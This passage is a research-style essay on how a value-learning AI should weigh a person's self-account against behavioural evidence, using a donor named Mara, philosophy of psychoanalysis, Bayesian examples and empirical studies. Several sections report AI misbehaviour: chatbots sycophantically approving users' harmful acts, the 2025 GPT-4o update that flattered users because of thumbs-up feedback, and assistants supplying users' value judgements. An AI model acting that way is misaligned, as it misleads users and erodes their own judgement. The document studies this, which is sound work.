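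When patients rejected his interpretations, Sigmund Freud often put this down to resistance, the mind's effort to keep a painful thought out of awareness. Freud (1937), in *Constructions in Analysis*, recalled a scientist's complaint that analysts play "Heads I win, tails you lose" with their patients. The scientist meant that analysts take a patient's agreement as proof that an interpretation is right, and dismiss any objection as resistance. *Konstruktionen in der Analyse* (2021), a commentary on the paper, adds that the person making this complaint may well be the patient.

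Freud thought the complaint unjust. He replied that an analyst should not take a yes at face value either, since a patient may agree in order to avoid going deeper. A no might be a fair objection, or resistance, or a sign that the interpretation was incomplete. He therefore gave more weight to what came next, such as a forgotten memory that fitted the interpretation and added to it, or a telling slip of the tongue.

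A value learner could similarly give more weight to Mara's yes if she went on to recall, without being asked, how hurt she was the year the printer left her name off the list. But an analyst who expects a certain motive also decides which memories fit it.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version of this objection. Popper (1957) recalls telling the psychiatrist Alfred Adler about a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory that feelings of inferiority drive people. Adler explained it at once, citing his "thousandfold" experience. Popper replied that with this new case his experience had presumably become "thousand-and-one-fold". Adler had interpreted each case by his theory and then counted it as support for the theory.

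Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had turned his drives to a higher purpose. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, so the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. A theory that can explain whatever people do gains no support from what they do.

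The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued, against Popper, that Freud's theory could be tested. Freud held that repressed homosexual desire causes paranoia. If he was right, paranoia should become rarer where people stop condemning homosexuality. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum mentions that he had proposed testing this claim with data from outside the consulting room.

Grünbaum (1985), in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, argues that what patients say in treatment is suspect as evidence. A patient picks up what the analyst expects and wants to please him, so suggestion may produce her agreement, as well as the memories and slips that Freud used to check it.

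According to Grünbaum, Freud answered this worry in a 1917 lecture with what Grünbaum calls the Tally Argument. It holds that only correct insight into the unconscious causes of a neurosis can cure it for good, and that only psychoanalysis can provide that insight. If a patient stays well, the interpretations must therefore have tallied with something real in her. *The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* (2022) describes the classic reply that therapy may work for reasons unconnected with repression or insight. Some patients also get better without any treatment. Other scholars doubt that Freud relied so heavily on cures. With a value learner, it would be easy to make the mistake of treating a good outcome as proof. If Mara accepts her assistant's account of her and feels relieved, her relief doesn't show that the account is true, because a comforting falsehood might relieve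 her as well.

Ludwig Wittgenstein saw a different role for the patient's agreement. He complained that Freud had made an "abominable mess" by confusing reasons with causes. Experiments can find the cause of a laugh whether or not the person who laughed agrees. But *Wittgenstein on Freud's 'abominable mess'* (2010) explains that he sometimes used "reason" to mean what someone says when asked why she did something, and sometimes what an experience meant to her when she thought about it further. On Wittgenstein's view, if a friend suggests that a joke amused you because it made fun of your boss, and you say "Yes, that's it", your agreement is the test of whether that was the reason.

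A person's agreement can't be the test of every claim about their motives. If it were, a patient could make any interpretation false by rejecting it, and an analyst could make it true by wearing her down. Mara's record of 8 named and 3 anonymous gifts is evidence about the causes of her behaviour, and her opinion doesn't change it. But her agreement does seem to be the test of what the printed list means to her. If she says that seeing her name makes her feel part of the town, and an observer says it makes her feel superior to her neighbours, it is hard to see what could show she was wrong unless she came to prefer another description.

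### How far an answer should move the estimate

When the question is whether Mara has the motive at all, probability gives a way to weigh her answer. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that she wants recognition and that she doesn't. If she has the wish, she denies it with probability 0.8, because she may be unaware of it or embarrassed by it. If she lacks it, she denies it with probability 0.95, since a few people admit to faults they don't have. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she has the wish, given her denial, is

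(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.4 / 0.875 ≈ 0.46

The denial hardly changes the estimate, because she would probably have denied the motive whether or not she had it. If she had volunteered that she likes being recognised, the estimate would have risen to 0.8, since people who want recognition are four times as likely to say this as people who don't.

Suppose the assistant first tells her that it has analysed years of her records and found that she gives for recognition. Many people would accept this from a machine whether or not it was true. If she agrees with probability 0.6 when she wants recognition and 0.5 when she doesn't, her agreement raises the estimate only to about 0.55.

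| Mara's answer | Probability if she has the wish | Probability if she doesn't | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies it | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Admits it unprompted | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Agrees after the machine suggests it | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Denies it after the machine suggests it | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

These numbers are invented. The updated estimate depends on the ratio between the two probabilities in each row and on the starting estimate. If the model had forecast Mara's giving so well that the observer began at 0.9, her denial would lower the estimate only to 0.88.

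The same arithmetic shows what is wrong with "Heads I win, tails you lose". The estimates after each possible answer, weighted by the probability of that answer, must average to the starting estimate. Before the machine makes any suggestion, Mara denies the motive with an overall probability of 0.875 and admits it with a probability of 0.125, and 0.875 × 0.457 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.5, the starting estimate. If her agreement would raise the estimate, her denial must lower it at least a little. An analyst who becomes more confident whichever answer he gets has made a mistake, or should have been more confident before he asked.

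Some denials can be evidence that a person has the motive. Suppose people with the motive deny it angrily with probability 0.3 and calmly with probability 0.5, while people without it do so with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.85. If the starting estimate is 0.5, an angry denial raises it to 0.75 and a calm one lowers it to 0.37, compared with 0.46 for denials in general. An observer who counts anger as evidence for the motive must therefore count a calm denial as stronger evidence against it. The observer also needs evidence that anger is more common among people who have the motive, because people also get angry when wrongly accused of vanity.

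Repeating the question can also mislead an observer. Suppose the assistant asks every week and treats each answer as fresh evidence. Ten yeses, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.6 to 0.5, would raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.86, and ten denials would lower it to about 0.10. But once Mara has answered, she will probably say the same thing next week whether or not it is true, so the later answers add almost nothing.

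### Agreeing with a machine

How much a person's agreement with a suggested motive shows depends mostly on how readily people accept motives they do not have. People tend to accept a vague description that would fit almost anyone as a description of themselves in particular, which is called the Barnum effect. In 1948, Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and then handed each of them the same profile, presented as an individual result. The students rated its accuracy at 4.26 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5, according to Gallerix's *The Barnum (Forer) Effect*.

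One of Forer's statements to students was that they had a strong need for others to like and admire them, which is close to the model's account of Mara. Her agreement with a statement that general would be almost no evidence for the account. Agreeing that she had once skipped an appeal because it printed no names would be stronger evidence, since that is false of most people. Ray Hyman, a psychologist who studied how fortune tellers impress their clients, thought a reading needed only a plausible case for why it should fit, because "the client will do the rest" (quoted by 18Forty).

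People also accept false readings when told they come from a machine. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people play an investment game and then read made-up predictions about their future investing, attributed to an AI, astrology or personality psychology. People who received favourable predictions rated the AI's about 5 out of 7 for validity and astrology's somewhat lower. Those who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's.

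Participants rated unfavourable predictions about 1.2 points less valid than favourable ones. So Mara might resist a true suggestion that she wants recognition and readily accept a false one that she gives out of pure kindness. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) links people's readiness to believe pleasant readings of themselves with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots trained on human feedback to tell users what they prefer to hear. Mara's agreement with a sycophantic assistant that praised her kindness would also be weak evidence of her motives.

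Feelings seem to be as open to suggestion as forecasts. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, told 12 people that an intelligent algorithm was judging the mood of their writing, but the gauge on the screen moved at random. Participants gave its accuracy a median rating of 5 out of 7. Some tested it by typing cheerful words and still concluded that it worked, and one who found it inaccurate blamed themselves for not writing enough. The sample was small, and the researchers already knew four of the participants.

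*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) describes a larger experiment in which 64 people saw real readings of the electrical activity of their skin, which rises with arousal. The system labelled the readings "alert and engaged" for some people and "stressed" for others, and gave the rest no label. The label influenced what people said they felt, and some overrode their own judgement because they thought the system knew something about their emotions that they didn't.

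The closest parallel to Mara's case is an experiment in which a supposed AI contradicted what people had said about themselves. Wang, Anyi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating AI Fallibility*, had students fill in a personality questionnaire and write a paragraph introducing themselves. At least a week later, ten of the students read what they took to be an AI's inferences from the paragraph. The researchers had written these to be the opposite of each student's questionnaire answers. Only two students called their reading "not accurate at all", and the others gave it 2 or 3 out of 5. One student who had rated hers very inaccurate was relieved to learn that it was fake, because she had worried that other people saw her that way.

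However, a rating of 2 or 3 out of 5 is not full agreement. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 198 people, those who read false inferences about themselves trusted the AI less than those who read accurate ones. People can evidently tell false inferences from accurate ones some of the time, at least for traits they know well. If people without the wish for recognition accepted the machine's claim with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, Mara's agreement would raise the estimate to 0.75 instead of 0.55. None of these experiments measured how often people with and without a hidden motive agree that they have it, which would require knowing by some other means who has the motive.

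Later studies also found that some people resist what a machine tells them about themselves. In *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small study of smartwatches, users trusted themselves over the watch when they were certain how they felt, though a worse reading than they expected sometimes worried them. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) describes a system that reworded people's thoughts in the first person to make them more positive, but many participants still took the new wording as advice from an outsider. One participant said they didn't care what an AI thought, "because it doesn't think". Such resistance does not make people's answers more informative, because someone who dismisses whatever a machine says will deny a true motive as readily as a false one.

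The pull to agree with a machine comes partly from its reputation. In an experiment with over 100 people, *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* found that participants rated an artificial agent as more competent and trustworthy than a person who had performed identically. Some of AI's reputation for reading personality has the same weakness as the Facebook study, because researchers score the machine against people's own answers. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* notes this limit in research where AI systems inferred people's personalities from their writing or speech.

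An assistant can also change someone's account of herself without suggesting anything. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, randomly assigned people to talk with the chatbot GPT-4o about personal or impersonal subjects. After personal conversations, people's ratings of their own personalities moved closer to the traits the chatbot showed on a personality scale, and the shift was larger in longer conversations. The researchers measured how people described themselves, not how they behaved afterwards, and people who were easier to influence may have chosen to talk for longer. Even so, a year of daily talks with an assistant may have partly shaped Mara's account of herself.

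PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) reports that applicants emphasise their analytical side when they believe an AI is assessing them, because they assume that machines value logic. Mara might likewise tell an assistant something different from what she tells her sister. The probabilities of denial and agreement therefore depend on who asks, and an observer can't assume they are the same in another setting.

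### When a denial is a commitment

All of this treats Mara's answer as a report that is either true or false. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that people often do more than report when they state their own attitudes. Someone asked whether she thinks it will rain looks at the sky, not into her own mind, and says what she believes by making up her mind about the weather. Moran calls such a statement an avowal, and he thinks that intentions and many other attitudes work the same way. If a friend asks Mara why she plans to give next month, she can consider what makes giving worthwhile. When she answers "to feed people", she is telling the friend which reason she means to act on.

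Moran contrasts this with a patient whose analyst convinces her that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. She does not believe that the parent wronged her by dying, so she can only conclude from the evidence that she must be angry. She knows about her anger as she might know about somebody else's. Mara would be in the same position if her record led her to disown the wish for recognition.

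Her statement "I don't care who knows" can therefore be a report of what has moved her so far, which conflicts with the record, or a commitment not to treat recognition as a reason for giving. Her past gifts can't refute the commitment, just as a smoker's past cigarettes can't refute his decision to quit. They suggest, though, that she will find the commitment hard to keep.

Her later behavior can show whether she meant her denial as a commitment. She might ask the food bank to leave her name off the list, or set a private reminder for anonymous appeals. If her anonymous gifts then rise from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, her denial will have become more accurate partly because she made it. If she changes nothing and still checks each new list for her name, the denial was probably only a pleasant description of herself.

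Moran's account works best for attitudes that respond to reasons, and the addict cannot end his craving by concluding that it is pointless. In *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), the philosopher Quassim Cassam objects that people's attitudes often fail to match the reasons they see, and that people usually need evidence to learn about their own character or values, just as they do to learn about someone else's. Nothing Mara decides now can change why she gave last March. She can only work out her motive from evidence, though that evidence includes memories nobody else has.

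A person can also use a commitment as an excuse. Moran borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. If the gambler treats his resolution as a fact about himself that will hold him back, he will be surprised at the gaming table, where it restrains him only as far as he keeps holding himself to it. Mara could make the same mistake by declaring that she does not care about recognition and then assuming that this settles the question.

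Mara's agreement with a machine's suggestion may be poor evidence that the suggestion is true, but agreeing may still change how she behaves. In an earlier study that Springer and colleagues describe, a program wrote personality profiles from people's social media posts, and users hesitated to correct their profiles even when they disagreed. One concluded, "that's who the system says I am". In choice blindness experiments, people have also defended choices they never made. If Mara accepted a false reading, she might start looking for her name on the list and choosing dinners with printed programmes, because that is what someone who loves recognition does. The model's forecasts would then come true even though its first description of her was wrong.

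## What happens when systems follow behaviour, or follow the self-image?

No deployed system models anyone as closely as the imagined assistant models Mara, but hundreds of millions of people use systems that follow behaviour or self-image in cruder ways. Social media companies rank posts largely by what users do, such as clicking, replying and lingering. Chatbot companies train their products partly on whether users approve of the answers, and the chatbots tend to accept the user's own account of a situation. Researchers have measured some of the problems with each approach.

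### When more engagement means less welfare

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use the example of a party to explain how a platform that honestly tries to please its users can make them worse off. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl. They add that the right answer depends on the food, since most guests who finish a bowl of salad would be happy to have more.

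Their mathematical model divides each user into two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self decides whether to stay only when the item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how the impulsive self will behave once the app is open.

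Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time it takes to view one item.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness.

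A session has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains v − W per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the user gets nothing from the items but can't leave until one of them fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the phases gives:

Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

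Average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

If the welfare figure is negative, the reflective self never opens the app, so the session length is zero. Suppose that W is 1, v is 1.5, and a platform tries out several kinds of content:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
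| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish than that | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.933 | 15 | 7.5 |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell whether a user who views 15 items has gained 7.5 units of welfare or none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how strongly its content tempts users to keep going, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare, and any stronger setting makes the platform's most engaged user suddenly quit.

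Moreish content isn't always bad for people. Suppose that v also rises with moreishness, from 1.5 to 1.7 when p is 0.5. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6 and session length from 10 to 11, so engagement is a good guide to welfare up to that point. If v keeps rising at the same rate, sessions lengthen to about 19 items, but welfare falls to zero.

These results depend on counting only the reflective self's welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the person's actual ones, which is a normative assumption. Hanson, who wants unconscious interests to have some weight, might also count the impulsive self's enjoyment of the extra items. A platform that could predict which users would delete the app, and not just how long they would stay, would have to represent something like the reflective self, so the results are not an argument against predictive accuracy in general. Kleinberg and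 colleagues suggest that even a small amount of data beyond session length would help platforms learn which kind of content they are offering.

They also cite experiments in which researchers got people to stop using social media. The participants did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. This fits the model, although people might feel better for other reasons, such as sleeping more.

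### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Gorman and Armstrong's simulated recommender exploited its users' weaknesses, but the simulation could not show whether real platforms do this. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for a gap between users' behaviour and their stated wishes on Twitter (now X). Twitter's algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying or lingering on it for two minutes, and ranked tweets by these predictions.

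In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked participants about every tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

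The researchers measured the differences in standard deviations, based on how much the ratings of the recent tweets varied. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24), and left readers feeling somewhat worse about those opponents (0.17). They also left readers feeling more of every emotion the researchers asked about, including both happiness and anger. The researchers had expected the algorithm's tweets to make people happier and less angry, since users who feel good might come back more often.

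Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets (0.06). They liked its political tweets less than the recent ones (0.18), although Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The drawback of following behaviour was therefore concentrated in political tweets. For most tweets, engagement was a reasonable guide to what people said they wanted.

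Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that followed stated wishes. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader answered "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each reader's ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan, and it made readers happier. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same, and people's feelings about either side did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's algorithm.

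Ranking by stated wishes could therefore leave people with a more comfortable and one-sided view of politics. The ranking may still reflect what they value. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, in which case many users might endorse that preference on reflection. The harm would then fall partly on other people, as it does when Tom's assistant accepts his view of his staff.

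A small change to the ranking reduced this problem. Because there are only three possible scores, many tweets tie, and the original version broke ties at random. When the researchers ranked less hostile tweets first among those that tied, the feed contained much less hostility without showing people more from their own side. This version follows what users say they want, but its designers decide what matters when users have no preference.

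The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, roughly half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm. With a larger pool, it might have found civil tweets from opponents that people were glad to see. The researchers added this analysis after planning the study, and a quick "yes" to a tweet is not a considered endorsement. Lasting effects on attitudes are also uncertain. Milli and colleagues cite experiments that changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts and found no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

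### Chatbots that take the user's side

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually describe it from their own point of view, including why they acted as they did. A sycophantic chatbot accepts that description. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often this happens and how it affects people.

Researchers gave 11 chatbot models more than 11,000 requests for advice and statements about things the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved of the user's behaviour 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts where the forum had decided that the writer was, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. For statements about harmful acts,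 such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47% of the time. The researchers tested the models in 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

The choice of human judges affects these comparisons. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to the journal, described in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they also flatter. Cheng and colleagues replied that they wanted the view of outsiders with no stake in the conflict, and that ratings from paid online workers gave similar results. They left open whether a friend's judgments would have been closer to the chatbots'. If a user wants an outside opinion, Meng's objection matters less for the 2,000 Reddit conflicts, because a flattering friend would not give one either.

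In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues reported three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how sycophancy affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

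People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were about half a point less willing to make amends by apologising, improving the situation or changing their behaviour. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a single reply, and the effects were larger. People who read an approving reply were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends, compared with 10% in the live conversations. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones.

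The experiments compare approval with condemnation, neither of which a good adviser would normally offer. Without a neutral version, they don't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants who decided against apologising may have owed no apology. What people say they will do after a conflict can also differ from what they do.

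Still, approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. This suggests how flattery might do harm even if every statement in it is true. If a user says she left a friend out to protect the rest of the group, the chatbot can accept her motive and still ask how the friend felt. Steiner's proposal to use separate models for values and facts would allow this, because the user's account of her motive would not determine the system's forecast of her friend's reaction.

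Participants trusted the same reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much. The influence was stronger among those who considered their adviser objective.

The experiments show that people can become less likely to question their own account of their conduct when a system sides with it. If Mara's assistant kept agreeing that she gave purely from kindness, she would probably become surer of it. The experiments do not directly test her case, though, because none of the participants heard a claim about a motive they had denied.

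### Approval as a training signal

Participants in these experiments preferred the flattering chatbots, rating their replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and saying they were more likely to return. Training a chatbot to earn high ratings will therefore tend to make it more sycophantic. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, had already reported in a 2024 paper that AI assistants are generally sycophantic, probably in part because people prefer sycophantic answers.

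A 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, demonstrated the problem publicly. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement on the matter, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI had been using signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape the model's behaviour, and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

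A thumbs-up is behaviour, just as continuing to watch a series is. A user who clicks it after being told he was right all along reveals a liking for praise. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them. So a system can end up following people's self-image because its designers followed their behaviour. The chatbot repeats the user's flattering account because people reward it for doing so, though few people seeking advice would say beforehand that they want an adviser who agrees with them whatever they have done.

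The evidence on sycophancy therefore counts against accepting what people say about themselves in the moment. It counts much less against the endorsement standard, because a chatbot that withholds the other side of the story makes reflection harder.

OpenAI also has a set of written principles for its models, the Model Spec, and says it uses feedback to teach models how to apply them. These principles were in place when it released the update but did not prevent the failure. Even a rule against flattery that worked perfectly would not settle how to treat Mara. Accepting her denial would be flattery if the denial is false, and contradicting it would be a mistake if it is true, but the rule does not help the assistant tell which is the case.

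### When the AI supplies the judgement

A system can also replace a person's view of what matters with its own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team calls a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

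A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each problem. They used Claude models to screen the conversations and rate the potential in each one as none, mild, moderate or severe. They then looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

| What the AI might distort | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations rated severe | Share with signs of actual harm |
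|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have between 10,000 and 76,000 severe cases a day in which the user relied on the AI for value judgements. The researchers rated 7,883 conversations as moderate or severe for this kind of reliance, about one in 190 if they all came from the 1.5 million. Risk also depends heavily on the subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

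In the typical value-judgement case, users asked the AI questions such as "am I wrong" and "what should I do", often dozens of times in a conversation. The AI told them that a partner was toxic or manipulative, or that they should leave, and seldom asked what they wanted from a relationship. Users usually accepted these verdicts without pushing back. Most of the verdicts were about other people or the user's conduct, and fewer were about the user's worth. The study is therefore better evidence that people let an AI judge for them than that an AI gives them a false picture of their motives.

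The finding of no actual harm to value judgements is only weakly reassuring, because the researchers could detect harm only if a user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. A user who had fully adopted the AI's judgement would see nothing to complain about. The ratings are also uncertain. Over 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would meet that standard for every conversation except the severe ones.

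In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more thumbs-up than average. Their share also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, though a change in who was giving feedback might explain it. They also tested a model of the kind used to score answers in Anthropic-style training. Although it was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the answer with more disempowerment potential higher. The researchers acknowledge that high ratings may reflect the weakness of short-term feedback or a real wish to let someone else decide.

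Under the study's definition, an assistant that shows Mara she gives more often when her name appears makes her beliefs more accurate. If it then tells her that recognition is what she really values, it makes a judgement that the researchers think each person has to make for herself. An assistant that hides the record to spare her feelings also disempowers her, because it leaves her with a false belief.

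The clearest signs of harm came from people who regretted sending messages the AI had written for them, often to a partner or relative. Some said "it wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their intuition. Sharma and colleagues take such remarks as a sign that the message did not fit the person's values, and they may be right. But many of these messages led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and someone whose angry message has backfired has an obvious reason to blame the AI. If the AI had expressed the anger accurately, a person who said "it wasn't me" would be denying a real motive, as Mara did. It would help to know whether users also disown AI-written messages that get the reply they hoped for.

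## What should a value learner do while the two disagree?

Mara's assistant cannot wait for someone to settle whether recognition is one of her values, because the next appeal will arrive anyway. It needs a rule for acting in the meantime, and each of the obvious rules fails in some cases.

If the assistant follows the accurate model, it will serve Mara's weaknesses as readily as her values, because a model can predict her choices well without distinguishing her wants from her biases. It might order the addict's drug one day and book him into a clinic the next, because the best model of him includes both wishes.

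Following Mara's account instead works well if she simply forgets the anonymous appeals. But a value learner that follows this rule also keeps her mistakes about herself, including factual ones such as her belief that she gives equally often whether or not anyone knows.

If the assistant weighs both accounts, the designer has to choose the weights, because nothing in Mara's record fixes them, so the approach may be less fair than it sounds. The compromise can also serve her poorly whichever account is right. Suppose the assistant books one dinner a year and quietly sends the rest of the money to the food bank. That wastes the price of the dinner if she cares only about the hungry, and gives her only one evening of thanks a year if thanks are all she wants.

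Under Steiner's split, the assistant uses the accurate model to make forecasts and her own account to set goals, which avoids the factual mistakes. But it then manages her through a motive she says she does not have, and if she does value recognition, it will never try to get her any.

The remaining rule is to tell Mara the pattern and ask her about it. When Dai described his agent with an unconscious master and a conscious slave, a commenter asked what would happen if someone told the slave about the master and asked it what should be done. Dai replied that he did not know, and that it was one of his own questions too. But Mara's answer would be weak evidence, the question itself may change what she thinks of herself, and some people would rather not be told. For the addict the rule adds nothing, because he already knows about his craving and has said what he wants done about it.

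### A worked choice

The assistant's choice depends on its beliefs and on the standard it uses, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.4 to Mara valuing both helping and recognition, 0.4 to the printed list only reminding her to give, and 0.2 to her valuing only recognition and giving anonymously out of habit. It can arrange public thanks, set up private reminders, or tell her about the pattern and ask her about it. Each payoff is how well a year of the arrangement would serve her, on a scale from 0 to 10.

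| Act | Mixed motives (0.4) | Reminder (0.4) | Habit (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange public thanks | 10 | 2 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Set up private reminders | 6 | 10 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Tell her and ask | 8 | 9 | 5 | 7.8 |

The expected value of asking is 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.8. Under each reading some other act scores higher, but the lowest payoff for asking is 5. That 5, in the habit column, reflects the chance that she denies the wish and ends up with reminders she doesn't value. If she were certain to deny it, that payoff would fall to 0 and asking would score 6.8, the same as public thanks.

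The payoffs leave out the downsides of asking, such as Mara's time and embarrassment. If these lower the payoff of asking by 0.5, asking is still best, at 7.3. If they lower it by 1, asking ties with public thanks, and if they lower it by more than 1, the assistant does better to arrange the thanks without asking.

All this counts recognition in full, as the accuracy standard does. Now suppose that satisfying a rejected motive counts for nothing.

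| Act | Mixed motives (0.4) | Reminder (0.4) | Habit (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange public thanks | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Set up private reminders | 6 | 10 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Tell her and ask | 6 | 9 | 0 | 6.0 |

Private reminders are now best. The assistant's beliefs about Mara haven't changed, so the difference comes entirely from the standard. Better evidence about the three readings wouldn't help under this standard, because no other act scores higher than reminders under any of them. It would help a lot under the accuracy standard, where an assistant that knew which reading was true could score 10 every time, 3.2 more than it can expect from public thanks.

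The second table assumes that Mara would still reject the motive after seeing her record, and the assistant doesn't know that. Let w be the probability that she would endorse it, so that recognition counts in full with probability w and for nothing otherwise. The expected values are then:

- Public thanks: 3.2 + 3.6w
- Private reminders: 6.4
- Telling her and asking: 6.0 + 1.8w

Asking is better than reminders when w is above 2/9, or about 0.22. Hanson guessed that most people, if forced to be honest, would admit that they care less about their ideals than they had claimed. An assistant that gave his guess even a one-in-four chance of being right about Mara should ask, provided that asking is almost no trouble. Unless asking is a lot of trouble, public thanks without asking is not the best option at any value of w. The same formulas apply to the rule that weighs both, where w is a discount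 on recognition instead of a probability.

### Deciding for patients who cannot answer

Doctors have long faced a version of this problem when patients are unconscious or too confused to decide. The usual standard is substituted judgment, under which a surrogate, most often a relative, should choose what the patient would have chosen.

Surrogates are only moderately good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) discusses 16 studies in which people said what treatment they would want in imagined emergencies and their surrogates guessed the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time over 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. A later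 review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71% across studies.

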